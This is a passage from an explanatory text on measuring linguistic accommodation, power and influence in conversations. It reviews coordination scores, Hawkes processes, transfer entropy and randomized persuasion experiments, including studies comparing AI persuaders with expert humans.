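Here "count" is the logarithm of how often that type of word appeared in the previous message, and "power" records whether the writer of that message had high or low power. If b₃ is positive, people respond more strongly to the words of the powerful. b₃ was positive in the court data. For Wikipedia, the overall estimate was not significant, but the estimates for five of the fourteen word classes were. Xu and colleagues used those five from then on so that a power effect would have the best chance of appearing.

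They then added the length of the previous message. In this full model, b₃ became negative for the court (−0.103) and practically zero for Wikipedia (0.001). Taken at face value, the court result means that lawyers and Justices responded *less* to the function words of the more powerful side.

This result depends on how the model treats length. The table gives the z-score of b₃, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance). Values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant.

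| What the model allows length to do | Supreme Court | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Have one effect, whoever wrote the message | 15.02 | 3.72 |
| Also change how strongly people respond to the count | 10.90 | 3.85 |
| Have a different effect when the writer is powerful | −5.61 | −0.74 |
| All of these at once, in any combination | −9.95 | 0.14 |

The power effect remains after controlling for message length. It disappears or reverses only when the model lets length matter more in messages from powerful people. Models that do this fit the data better, which is a good reason to prefer them. Power and length were barely correlated in either dataset (−0.059 and −0.018), but people respond differently to long messages depending on who wrote them. For instance, lawyers may answer a Justice's long question at length, while Justices may respond to a long speech with a brief interruption.

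Whether to control for message length depends on the claim being tested. To show that lawyers pick up a Justice's function words, a study has to remove the effect of length, because long answers contain more words of every kind. That control isn't needed if the aim is only to find out whether a transcript shows who has more power, since answering at length may itself be a sign of lower power. But the function words may then be unnecessary, so a useful comparison would be a program that uses only how closely each person's message length follows the other's.

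Xu, Cole and Reitter, in *Linguistic alignment is affected more by lexical surprisal rather than social power*, controlled for surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the words in a message are. The power effect again reversed in court and lost significance on Wikipedia. They added up the surprisal of every word, so longer messages score higher and the result is not really independent evidence. When they controlled instead for how closely words of the same type cluster within a message, the effect reversed in court but survived on Wikipedia.

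### Other measures and assigned power

Several studies still find that power matters. Noble and Fernández (2015), in *Centre Stage*, repeated the Wikipedia comparison with their own word lists. Coordination towards administrators averaged 0.0185, compared with 0.0048 towards other editors. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. An editor's position in the network of who replies to whom mattered somewhat more. Among the few hundred best-connected editors, being an administrator made no detectable difference, though a modest difference could go undetected in a group that small. Noble and Fernández did not control for message length, so their result does not rule it out as an explanation.

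People may also copy the structure of each other's sentences. In *Follow my Language! Effect of Power Relations on Syntactic Alignment*, Boghrati and Dehghani (2018) studied two collections of conversations and found that people with low power aligned their syntax with that of people with high power, but not the reverse, which extends the pattern beyond word classes. But longer sentences have room for more structures, so tests of syntactic alignment also need to check for the effect of length.

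Experiments can better rule out personality because the researcher decides who has power. In *Characterizing the linguistic chameleon*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned twelve people to be "judges" and twelve to be "workers". Each worker pitched a business idea to each judge in a five-minute conversation, making 144 conversations in total, and the judges could raise the workers' pay. Another sixteen people discussed ideas as equals.

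Muir and colleagues calculated each person's usual percentages of nine types of function word instead of using the coordination score. They then measured whether the person moved towards their conversation partner's percentages (a positive score) or away from them (a negative score). Percentages do not automatically rise with length, so the simplest version of the objection does not apply.

Workers moved towards the judge in 39% of conversations, and judges moved towards the worker in 24%. On average, however, both groups moved away from each other, with mean scores of −0.11 for workers and −0.26 for judges. The workers only diverged less than the judges, which does not quite fit the idea that people adapt to the powerful.

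The equals scored −0.26 and −0.24, about the same as the judges. Lacking power seems to have changed how people spoke, while having power did not. This supports the idea that people adapt to those above them more than the idea that the powerful hold back. The comparison is loose because the equals took part in separate sessions.

Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic style accommodation shapes impression formation and rapport in computer-mediated communication*, repeated the experiment by instant message. In one version people kept the same role, and in another they swapped halfway. Workers again diverged less than judges, scoring −0.16 against −0.23 when roles were fixed and −0.09 against −0.22 when they were swapped. Fixed personality traits can't explain the difference in the swapped version, because the same people played both roles.

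However, workers pitched and judges asked questions, and these tasks call for different words regardless of who has power. A cleaner experiment would give both people the same task and let only one of them decide the other's pay.

Personality still seems to affect who responds to a lack of power. In the face-to-face study, people who scored high on Machiavellianism (a readiness to exploit others) accommodated more as workers than as judges, as did people who closely monitor the impression they make. Those who scored low on Machiavellianism showed no such difference. The study measured eleven traits in only forty participants, so some of these patterns could be due to chance, but they suggest that accommodation can be strategic even in words people hardly notice.

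Language models playing human roles reproduce the asymmetry only weakly, if at all. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models act out pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. For each of eight word classes, they counted a speaker as adapting if the speaker's usage was closer to the other role's norm than to their own role's. In every model, the low-status characters adapted on slightly more classes than the high-status ones, but the differences were not significant. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 adapted on only about four of the eight classes, the number expected by chance.

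In conversations simulated by the same two models, high-status characters used "we" clearly more and "I" clearly less than low-status ones, as powerful people do in some human studies. Simulated conversations can therefore reproduce one sign of power and miss another, so they are a risky substitute for human data when testing a measure.

### Whether adapting improves the impression

People may adapt to win approval. Participants in Muir and colleagues' experiments rated their interlocutor after every conversation, and whether adapting won approval depended on who was adapting and how they were talking.

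| Who accommodated more | Ratings from the other person, face to face | Ratings from the other person, by instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Higher rapport and social attractiveness | No detectable change |
| Judges | No detectable change in rapport or attractiveness | Lower rapport; lower social or task attractiveness, depending on the version |
| Equals | No detectable change in rapport or attractiveness | Higher rapport and task attractiveness |

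In face-to-face conversations, people who accommodated more also came across as better communicators, whatever their role. The effect on rapport was small. A worker whose accommodation score was one standard deviation above the other workers' average would be expected to score about 0.3 points higher on rapport, where ratings typically varied by 3.7 points.

The damage to judges' ratings is more surprising. Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2016), in *When Communication Accommodation Backfires*, suggest that workers expected the person judging them to keep some distance and disliked it when they didn't. They compare this to a lawyer who seems patronising after dropping into informal language with a defendant. Typed messages may make the problem worse, because people can't see a friendly face and have little to go on except the other person's role.

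These findings don't show that accommodation *caused* the ratings, because power was randomly assigned but accommodation was not. A judge who senses that a conversation is going badly may adapt to try to rescue it, and the low rating would then reflect the bad conversation. The face-to-face data hint at this, since workers who accommodated more felt that they had less in common with the judge and less rapport. They may have been trying to repair a poor conversation, or adapting reluctantly because their pay depended on it. Either way, a high accommodation score is weak evidence that the speaker likes the other person.

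Results for groups have a similar limit. In *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker studied 70 small groups and found that those whose members used function words at more similar rates were more cohesive. Their measure, style matching, does not show who adapted to whom, or whether the similarity came before the cohesion. To settle the causal question, a researcher would have to vary accommodation. For example, a chatbot could match the style of some randomly chosen users and not others, while keeping the content and length of its messages the same.

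### Checks before accepting a claim about power

Someone who claims to have found power in a transcript should be able to supply the following:

1. **Evidence of power from outside the transcript.** This could be a job title, a vote or control over someone's pay. The claim should say whether it concerns status or dependence, since the two can point in opposite directions.
2. **Separate scores for each direction, with the counts behind them.** A reader can then recalculate the scores against replies to messages *without* the feature, which removes the distortion that arises when one side uses the feature more often.
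3. **The same comparison at similar lengths.** The imbalance should persist among exchanges whose messages and replies are about equally long. If the analyst uses a regression instead, the model should let the effect of length differ between powerful and less powerful speakers.
4. **A shuffled version.** The analyst should shuffle each person's replies within a conversation and calculate the imbalance again. If it stays the same, the subject or the setting probably produced it.
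5. **The same people with and without power.** Random assignment is best, provided that both roles involve the same kind of talk. A promotion is weaker evidence because a person's duties change with it.
6. **Accuracy in a setting the program has not seen.** The analyst should compare it with the accuracy of a program that uses only message length, and state how many messages each prediction needed. An average over thousands of exchanges says very little about one phone call to a help desk.

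## Estimating who moves whom in a group conversation

Suppose Sam's team discusses a new rule in a group chat after the call about Dana's password. His manager, Ruth, proposes that staff phone employees back before resetting a password. Omar, a colleague, writes, "Agreed, callbacks make sense." Sam, who has been defending the old practice, writes, "Fine, let's do callbacks." Ruth's argument, Omar's agreement, or the discovery that he was outnumbered may have moved him.

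Scoring each pair of speakers separately can attribute influence to the wrong person. Omar wrote just before Sam, so a coordination score would count Sam's "callbacks" as a response to Omar, even if Sam was still thinking about Ruth's message. The number of directed pairs also grows quickly, from six with three speakers to ninety with ten, and a transcript often doesn't show who is answering whom.

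Even a perfect record of a group conversation would not settle how to divide the credit for changing someone's mind. If Ruth or Omar alone would have been enough to persuade Sam, removing either of them changes nothing, so a comparison with and without each speaker gives both an influence of zero. If Sam gives way only to a majority, removing either one changes the outcome, so each gets full credit for the same change. Any method for groups needs a rule for such cases, even if the rule is implicit.

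### Who steers the discussion

One approach looks for behaviour that people associate with influence. Strzalkowski, Broadwell and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Socio-Cultural Phenomena in Discourse*, recruited people for online group chats and scored each participant on several behaviours:

- **Topic control** means setting the subject. Its indices include the share of topics a person introduces and how often the group returns to them. A topic is any noun phrase that someone mentions again later.
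- **Task control** means steering the group's work, for example by giving instructions or proposing what to do next.
- **Disagreement** is a person's share of all the remarks in the chat that reject what someone else said. For a pair, it is the share of the turns between them that do so.
- **Involvement** is how much of the substance a person contributes, such as their share of the turns and of the content words.

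In one 90-minute chat, seven people chose a job candidate from a set of résumés. A participant labelled LE introduced 23 of the 90 topics, or 26%, compared with an average of 14% per participant. Another participant, KI, made 26% of the remarks about how to organise the discussion, which indicates high task control, but ranked only fourth on topic control. A single ranking of who led would hide the difference between these two kinds of control.

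Strzalkowski, Shaikh and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Leadership and Influence in Multi-party Online Discourse*, separate leadership from influence. The host of a panel debate leads by asking the questions and ending the session, but may contribute no ideas that anyone adopts. To measure influence, they drop task control and involvement from the leadership measures and add network centrality (how often others address a person or take up that person's topics) and argument diversity (how varied the person's vocabulary is).

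One of their indices, the cite score, counts only other people's mentions of a topic. In a chat about an applicant called Carla, one participant brings up her horses and mentions them again two turns later. The second mention makes "horses" a topic and adds to that person's share of topics, but it doesn't add to their cite score. The cite score therefore comes closer to measuring influence than the share of topics does, although people may also return to a topic because the task requires it. For example, whoever first types a candidate's name will get many citations.

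To test the scores, the researchers asked participants after each chat to rank one another on leadership and influence. They used some of these rankings to weight each behaviour. The resulting scores matched participants' rankings significantly better than a baseline in both English and Mandarin. Participants can judge influence better than outside annotators because they know whether they changed their own minds.

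Their rankings still record perceived influence, which may depend on how much each person talks. *Linguistic Markers of Influence in Informal Interactions* (Prabhumoye, Choudhary and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which people seemed more influential the more often they spoke or successfully interrupted. Many of the indices also rise with the amount a person says, since someone who writes more messages will usually introduce more topics and new words. The scores and the rankings could therefore agree because both reflect who talked most, so ranking people by word count alone would be a useful baseline.

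Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Topic Control to Detect Influence in Conversations using Nonparametric Topic Models*, use a measure that depends less on talkativeness. Their model divides a conversation into stretches with different mixes of topics, which it learns from the words that occur together. It jointly estimates the topics, where they change, and each speaker's tendency to change them. If Ruth changes the topic in 12 of her 40 turns and Omar in 4 of his 80, their rates are 30% and 5%, although Omar takes twice as many turns. But a moderator who reads out prepared questions, or someone who keeps wandering off the subject, will also have a high rate.

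Prabhumoye and colleagues looked for an effect on behaviour instead. On Ravelry, a social network for knitters, they checked whether people in a thread later used a knitting pattern mentioned in one of its posts. They assumed that everyone who posted in the thread during the following week had seen the post. They labelled a post influential if at least one of those people used the pattern or saved it for later, and 34% of posts qualified. Adopting a pattern is better evidence of influence than a reputation for it, but posts in busy threads are more likely to qualify by chance. Someone reading a thread about mittens may also have chosen a mitten pattern already.

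### Borrowed words and the timing of turns

Other methods estimate an influence weight for every pair of speakers from the flow of the conversation. Some use only the timing of turns. A *Hawkes process* is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In a conversation the events are remarks, and each person's rate of speaking at a given moment is

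rate = base rate + sum over others' earlier remarks of (weight × e^(−time since the remark/τ)).

The weight depends on who made the remark and who is reacting, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose Sam speaks 0.1 times a minute unprompted, Ruth's weight on him is 0.6 and τ is one minute. Just after Ruth finishes, his rate is 0.7 a minute. A minute later it has fallen to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.32. The rate doesn't depend on what the remarks say, so it is the same whether Sam is agreeing with Ruth or telling her she is wrong.

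*The Bayesian Echo Chamber* (Guo, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to words. In its model, a remark temporarily makes the words it contains more likely in other people's speech.

1. Give each speaker a personal habit, which is a positive number for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Before each remark, count the words that every other person has used so far, giving older uses less weight.
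3. Multiply each person's counts by that person's influence weight on the speaker, and add the results to the speaker's habit.
4. Divide by the total, so that the numbers become probabilities. The speaker's actual word choices vary around these.
5. Find the habits, influence weights and rates of fading that best explain the whole transcript, starting from the assumption that most influence weights are near zero.

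For example, let the numbers in Sam's habit add up to 100, with 0.1 for "callback". He would then use the word 0.1% of the time. Ruth has just spoken 20 words, two of them "callback", and enough time has passed for each to count half. Her discounted counts are 1 for "callback" and 10 in total. If her influence weight on Sam is 2 and Omar's is zero, the probability that a given word of Sam's next remark is "callback" becomes

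(0.1 + 2 × 1) / (100 + 2 × 10) = 1.75%.

The model can separate Ruth's influence from Omar's only because they sometimes use different words, or use the same words at different times. If Omar always repeats Ruth straight away, many combinations of weights explain Sam's words almost equally well.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on three Supreme Court cases and the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. They compared it with a Hawkes process fitted to the same conversations, and the two methods identified different people as influential.

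| Conversation | Most influential by words | Most influential by timing |
|---|---|---|
| *District of Columbia v. Heller* | Dellinger, the lawyer who spoke first | The Justices, over the lawyers |
| *12 Angry Men* | Jurors 8 and 3, and to a lesser extent 10 | Jurors 2, 5, 9 and 11 |

Much of this reflects the format, since the first lawyer introduces the vocabulary of the case and lawyers have to answer when a Justice asks them something. In the film, which is more revealing, Juror 8 persuades the others and Juror 3 is the last to give in, yet both score highly because they supply words that other people use. The timing model gives Juror 8 little influence because he spends much of the film answering questions.

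The word model predicted unseen parts of the conversations better than a model with no influence, and better than one that let topics change over time. This is evidence that slow topic drift isn't the full explanation. But the topic model used only five or ten time slices per conversation, so it could not follow quick changes of subject. A stricter comparison would be a model in which recent words become more likely regardless of who said them. If adding separate weights for each pair of speakers doesn't improve its predictions, the word model has picked up a shared subject rather than influence.

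In another test, Guo and colleagues made the word and timing models share one set of influence weights. The combined model predicted unseen data worse than the two models with separate weights, which suggests that words and timing do not reflect a single underlying influence. The shared weights closely resembled those estimated from words alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that words are more informative, but a transcript also contains far more words than turns, so words would tend to dominate any joint estimate.

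They also applied the model to 32 meetings of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee from 2006 to 2008. Two members who favoured higher rates, Fisher and Lacker, were prominent in the early meetings, when the committee raised rates. They became less prominent after the financial crisis began and the committee cut rates. The pattern makes sense, but rising inflation or a banking crisis could change both the members' vocabulary and their decisions without any member persuading another.

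These analyses leave out participants who say little. Justices Alito and Thomas each made fewer than ten remarks in *Heller*, so the analysis excluded them, although their votes helped decide the case.

*A convex model for linguistic influence in group conversations* (2016) takes a simpler approach, treating a speaker's word probabilities as a weighted average of those of the people they talk to. "Convex" means that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to one. If "callback" makes up 2% of Ruth's words, 0.5% of Omar's and 1.4% of Sam's, then weights of 0.6 for Ruth and 0.4 for Omar fit Sam's use of the word, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. The researchers looked for the weights that best fit the language as a whole. They tested the method on artificial data with known influence, a young child's conversations with her family, and Supreme Court cases.

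The averaging rule comes from De Groot's model of how people in a group combine their opinions. Its weights always sum to one, so it assigns influence even if nobody changed how Sam speaks. A weight of 0.6 for Ruth is only her share of the mixture. The average also ignores timing, so it may not distinguish a child who learns her mother's words from a mother who simplifies her speech to suit the child, since both can produce similar word probabilities.

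Similar weights can describe influence on people's judgements instead of on their words. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) uses simulations to explore a model of three people who revise their answers to an estimation problem as they talk, with a weight for each person's influence on each of the others. In a real group, a researcher could ask for everyone's estimate before and after each round, which would record changes of belief that one can only infer from a transcript.

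### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory offers a common unit for all these effects. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a choice with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose Ruth sends Sam one of two messages, equally often. He calls the employee back with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.5 after the other. Someone who doesn't know which message he got would expect a callback with probability 0.7, so their uncertainty is H(0.7) = 0.88 bits. For someone who knows the message, the uncertainty is either H(0.9) = 0.47 bits or H(0.5) = 1 bit, which averages 0.73 bits. The *mutual information* between the message and Sam's choice is the difference, 0.88 − 0.73, or about 0.15 bits. This can look deceptively small, but here it corresponds to a difference of 40 percentage points in the probability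 that Sam calls back.

*Transfer entropy* adds direction and takes account of habit. It measures how much Ruth's past helps to predict Sam's next move once his own past is known:

H(Sam's next move | Sam's past) − H(Sam's next move | Sam's past and Ruth's past).

Transfer entropy measures how much one person's past activity helps predict what another person does next, beyond what the second person's own past already predicts. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used it in *Information Transfer in Social Media* (2011) to map influence between users, and found that most friendship links did not help predict what people did next. They later applied it to the content of tweets in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012).

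*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) extends the measure to whole messages using a language model. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of Sam's reply twice, once with the full conversation available and once with Ruth's earlier messages blocked. The drop in prediction quality, in bits per token, is the *semantic transfer entropy* from Ruth to Sam.

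Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The information flow from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction, and 98% of conversations showed an imbalance in the same direction. This may partly reflect the fact that persuaders ask questions and persuadees answer them. A reply such as "Yes, I've heard of them" is easy to predict from the question, whether or not the person donates. The researchers judged the donation records unsuitable for checking whether a larger flow went with larger donations.

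Two of their other results also suggest that predicting someone's next words is different from changing their mind. When persuaders told personal stories, the transfer was about half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because replies to stories are hard to predict. In 133 counselling sessions meant to draw out clients' own reasons for changing their behaviour, the transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits in poor sessions and 0.76 in good ones, possibly because clients reply predictably when a therapist lectures.

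To score Ruth's influence in a group, the measure blocks her messages and leaves everyone else's visible to the language model. If Omar has repeated her proposal, the model can still find it in his message, so Ruth's score falls. Suppose Ruth's messages alone carry 0.6 bits of information about Sam's decision, Omar's alone carry 0.5, and the two together carry 0.7. Scoring each person's messages separately credits Ruth and Omar with a total of 1.1 bits, more than the 0.7 their messages carry together. Scoring each person with the other's messages visible gives Ruth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 bits and Omar 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the remaining 0.4 bits are credited to neither of them.

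*Partial information decomposition* deals with this by giving the overlap its own category. Goodall and colleagues set the overlap equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts, here 0.5 bits. Ruth then has 0.1 bits of her own and Omar has none. The remaining 0.1 bits are *synergy*, information available only when both people's messages are known, which might arise if Sam gives way to majorities. The choice of rule matters, because under this one the weaker of two informative sources never has any information of its own. The number of categories rises from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four. Goodall and colleagues tested the decomposition on student essays, with pairs of premises as the sources and the claim they support as the target, so how well it divides influence among speakers is still an open question.

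### Changing the message to test for a cause

A person's messages can carry information about someone's choice without influencing it. Suppose the security team issues an alert every second day, and Omar writes "call them back" on those days and "just reset it" on the others. Sam has muted Omar but reads the alerts, and he calls employees back 90% of the time on alert days and 50% of the time on other days. Omar's messages carry 0.15 bits of information about Sam's choice, the same as Ruth's did, but have no influence on it.

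Transfer entropy doesn't remove this problem unless the alerts are in the data. Goodall and colleagues state that a causal reading requires that nothing unrecorded drives both people's language, that the patterns of the conversation stay stable over time, and that the language model captures the relevant dependencies. Real conversations often violate the first two conditions. Social media data have the same problem. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) used the timing of posts to estimate which groups of British MPs and journalists led online discussion of topics such as Brexit, but a group can also appear to lead because it reacts to the news sooner.

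Researchers can solve this problem by controlling the messages. If they assign Omar's messages at random, the messages no longer depend on the alerts. With people, this gives an average effect over many occasions, while with artificial agents, researchers can replay the same moment with a different message.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, define the *causal influence of communication* in this way. They hold the situation fixed, give the listening agent each possible message in turn, and record the probabilities of its actions. The measure is the mutual information between message and action, averaged over many situations. (Developers have also used causal influence as a training reward, as in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).)

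Their experiment shows why the replay matters. Pairs of agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time in games with random payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's own next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the messages the agents learned to send still predicted their actions just as consistently. In the smallest games, the consistency score was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 without. The link arose because the same part of each agent's neural network produced both messages and actions, and it almost vanished when the researchers used separate parts for each.

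In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference to the listener's action. In the published influence scores, a message with no effect gets 1.386 in the smallest games, although the formula should give zero. The published minimums equal the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, so the scale seems to be shifted, and only the distance above the minimum indicates influence.

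Averaging over situations before calculating the score can also hide influence. Suppose a message leads Sam to call back when the caller sounds nervous and to reset the password when the caller sounds calm. If both situations are equally common, the message may seem to make no difference overall. Lowe and colleagues avoid this by calculating the effect separately for each situation.

Mutual information can also understate the influence of a repetitive speaker. If Ruth sends the first message 99% of the time, the mutual information between her message and Sam's choice is only about 0.007 bits, although he responds to each message exactly as before. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, instead use a *message effect*, which compares the listener's response to the actual message with the average response to alternatives that the researcher picks at random with equal probability.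 Ruth's usual message has an effect of about 0.17 bits however often she sends it.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the measure on pairs of agents that had to choose the better of two tools for a piece of fruit. One agent saw the fruit and the other saw the tools. Agents that could remember earlier turns chose correctly 97% of the time when they could communicate and 89% when they could not. In 78% of games, each agent influenced the other at least once. The agent that saw the fruit had the larger effect, probably because its partner did most of the reasoning and usually made the choice.

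### What a remark adds to the discussion

A remark can also advance a discussion without changing any particular person's view. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) defines *conversational information gain* as how far a remark advances the group's shared understanding of its topic. Annotators rated remarks from televised debates and community meetings on a scale from 1 (repeats or obstructs) to 4 (introduces a valuable new idea). Other annotators rated novelty, relevance and breadth (how widely the point applied). Novelty and relevance explained most of the overall rating, while breadth added little.

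A language model automates the scoring by breaking each remark into separate claims and comparing them with a running record of the speaker's earlier claims. It adds new claims to the record, revises old ones and ignores repetitions. The number of changes to the record correlated with the human ratings at 0.726 when the researchers counted only relevant remarks. The remark's length in words or word pieces correlated almost as strongly, at 0.697. When GPT-5 rated the remarks directly, its scores were closer to the annotators' average than a typical annotator's were.

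The score attributes influence to the wrong person. When Sam drops his objection and accepts callbacks, the record changes because his new claim contradicts his old one, so the score credits the change to his remark rather than Ruth's. The record could still help researchers study influence, since it marks when people reverse their stated positions. Researchers could then look at who had spoken to those people beforehand, although a shared cause might explain both the earlier remarks and the reversal.

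The researchers do something similar with moderators. In the debates, participants' remarks tended to be most informative right after the moderator stepped in, especially when the moderator confronted them with an opposing view. In the community meetings, the most informative remarks often came several turns later. However, moderators choose when to step in, and may do so just when a speaker is ready to say something new.

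### Choosing a method

The methods need different data and produce different errors. In the table, "direction" means whether a method can distinguish Ruth's influence on Sam from Sam's influence on Ruth.

| Method | Data needed | Direction | What it can mistake for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour scores | Transcript with labels for topics, replies and types of remark | No; one score per person | Talkativeness, or a role such as chairing |
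| Topic-shift model | Transcript with speakers | No; one rate per person | Reading out an agenda, or straying from the subject |
| Hawkes process | Start and end times of turns | Yes | Questions that oblige someone to answer |
| Bayesian Echo Chamber | Words and times | Yes | A shared subject, or speaking first |
| Convex combination | Samples of each person's language | In form; the mixture ignores timing | Similarity that existed before the conversation |
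| Transfer entropy | Ordered messages or actions, and a good predictive model | Yes | Predictable replies, or events that affect both people |
| Causal influence of communication | Agents whose messages a researcher can change | Yes | Little within the test, but the effect may be useless or short-lived |
| Conversational information gain | Transcript and a record of earlier claims | No; one score per remark | Useful information that changed nobody's mind |

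For a meeting that has already happened, the most informative data to add are usually each person's private opinions before and after it. If Sam supported callbacks before Ruth wrote anything, no influence weight between them can show that she persuaded him.

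## Measuring changes of belief and behaviour in experiments

Before the discussion about callbacks, Ruth could ask everyone to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with the statement "Staff should phone employees back before resetting a password", and ask again afterwards. If Sam goes from 40 to 55, the arguments may have persuaded him, but he may also have read about the Clorox case over lunch, or given the statement more thought the second time. To separate these explanations, Ruth would need to randomly assign people to either the discussion or a control group.

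### The standard experiment

The usual experiment on persuasion in conversation has six steps.

1. Choose a statement, and decide which way the persuader will argue.
2. Ask each participant to rate the statement.
3. Let chance assign each participant to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation.
4. Ask for the same rating again.
5. Compare the belief shifts of the two groups.
6. Contact the participants weeks or months later and ask once more.

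If the persuasion group's average rises from 52 to 63 and the control group's from 52 to 54, the estimated effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points. Papers often call these "percentage points", although they are points on the rating scale, not a share of people. An average effect of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that 15% of people moved by sixty and the rest did not change.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Each participant rated one of ten preselected statements about British policy. The choice of statement matters because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7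 points among people who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Some of that gap may be because the favourable group had less room to rise.

Each rating was the average of answers to three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, so a mistake on one question affected the rating less. Other studies use seven-point scales. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely the ratings vary. For example, an effect of 3 points with a standard deviation of 22 points is 0.14 standard deviations.

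The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups had a typed conversation and answered the same questions twice, so neither activity can explain a difference between the groups. But only the persuasion group spent a quarter of an hour thinking about the policy. To isolate the effect of the arguments, a researcher needs an impartial control conversation about the same policy.

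Dropout can undo the random assignment. If 900 of the 1,000 people in a persuasion group move by ten points and the other 100 don't move at all, the true average is nine points. If those 100 leave before the second rating, the measured average is ten. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four studies, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner and before giving the main answer. In two of the studies, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups. The researchers therefore calculated AI's lead under the least favourable assumption about who had left, and it stayed above zero.

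Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. The guess is easy for someone who rates a policy, hears fourteen minutes of argument for it and then sees the same question again. A control group doesn't correct for this, because its members heard no argument that would prompt the guess. Comparing two persuaders is safer, since people in both groups can make the same guess. It also helps to measure whether participants will spend money or effort, or to ask the question again months later.

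### How many people an experiment needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (standard deviation / true effect)².

In the formula, 1.96 is the number of standard errors an effect must reach to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold when the effect is real. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points and the true effect is 3 points, the formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (22/3)², or about 845 people per group.

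Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 1.5 points requires about 3,380 people per group. Distinguishing between two persuaders who move people by nine and ten points takes about 7,600 per group.

Collecting a rating before the conversation greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.73, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 22, which gives the 845 above. A researcher who compared only final ratings would need about 1,570 participants. Using regression to predict the final rating from the first, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would lower the number to about 730.

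Small studies miss effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 100 people per group, an estimate must reach about 6.1 points to be significant, which is twice the true effect in this example. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see mainly exaggerated estimates.

### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently, the pooled evidence showed no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel reported this in a December 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of seven earlier studies, according to Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that the results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Because the studies date from 2023 to 2025,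 the average describes older models. It also combines conversations with single messages, which are quite different tasks.

Lin and colleagues had already found large effects of conversation in election experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because an advertisement is short and nobody agrees in advance to pay attention to it. The experiments also measured stated preferences, which may not match votes.

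Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who are good at persuading, which neither body of work had done. Their study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees between October 2025 and May 2026. They first released it in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd-workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Conversations about policy had a median length of six turns and fourteen minutes.

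The experts had financial incentives to try hard. The top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
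|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd-workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

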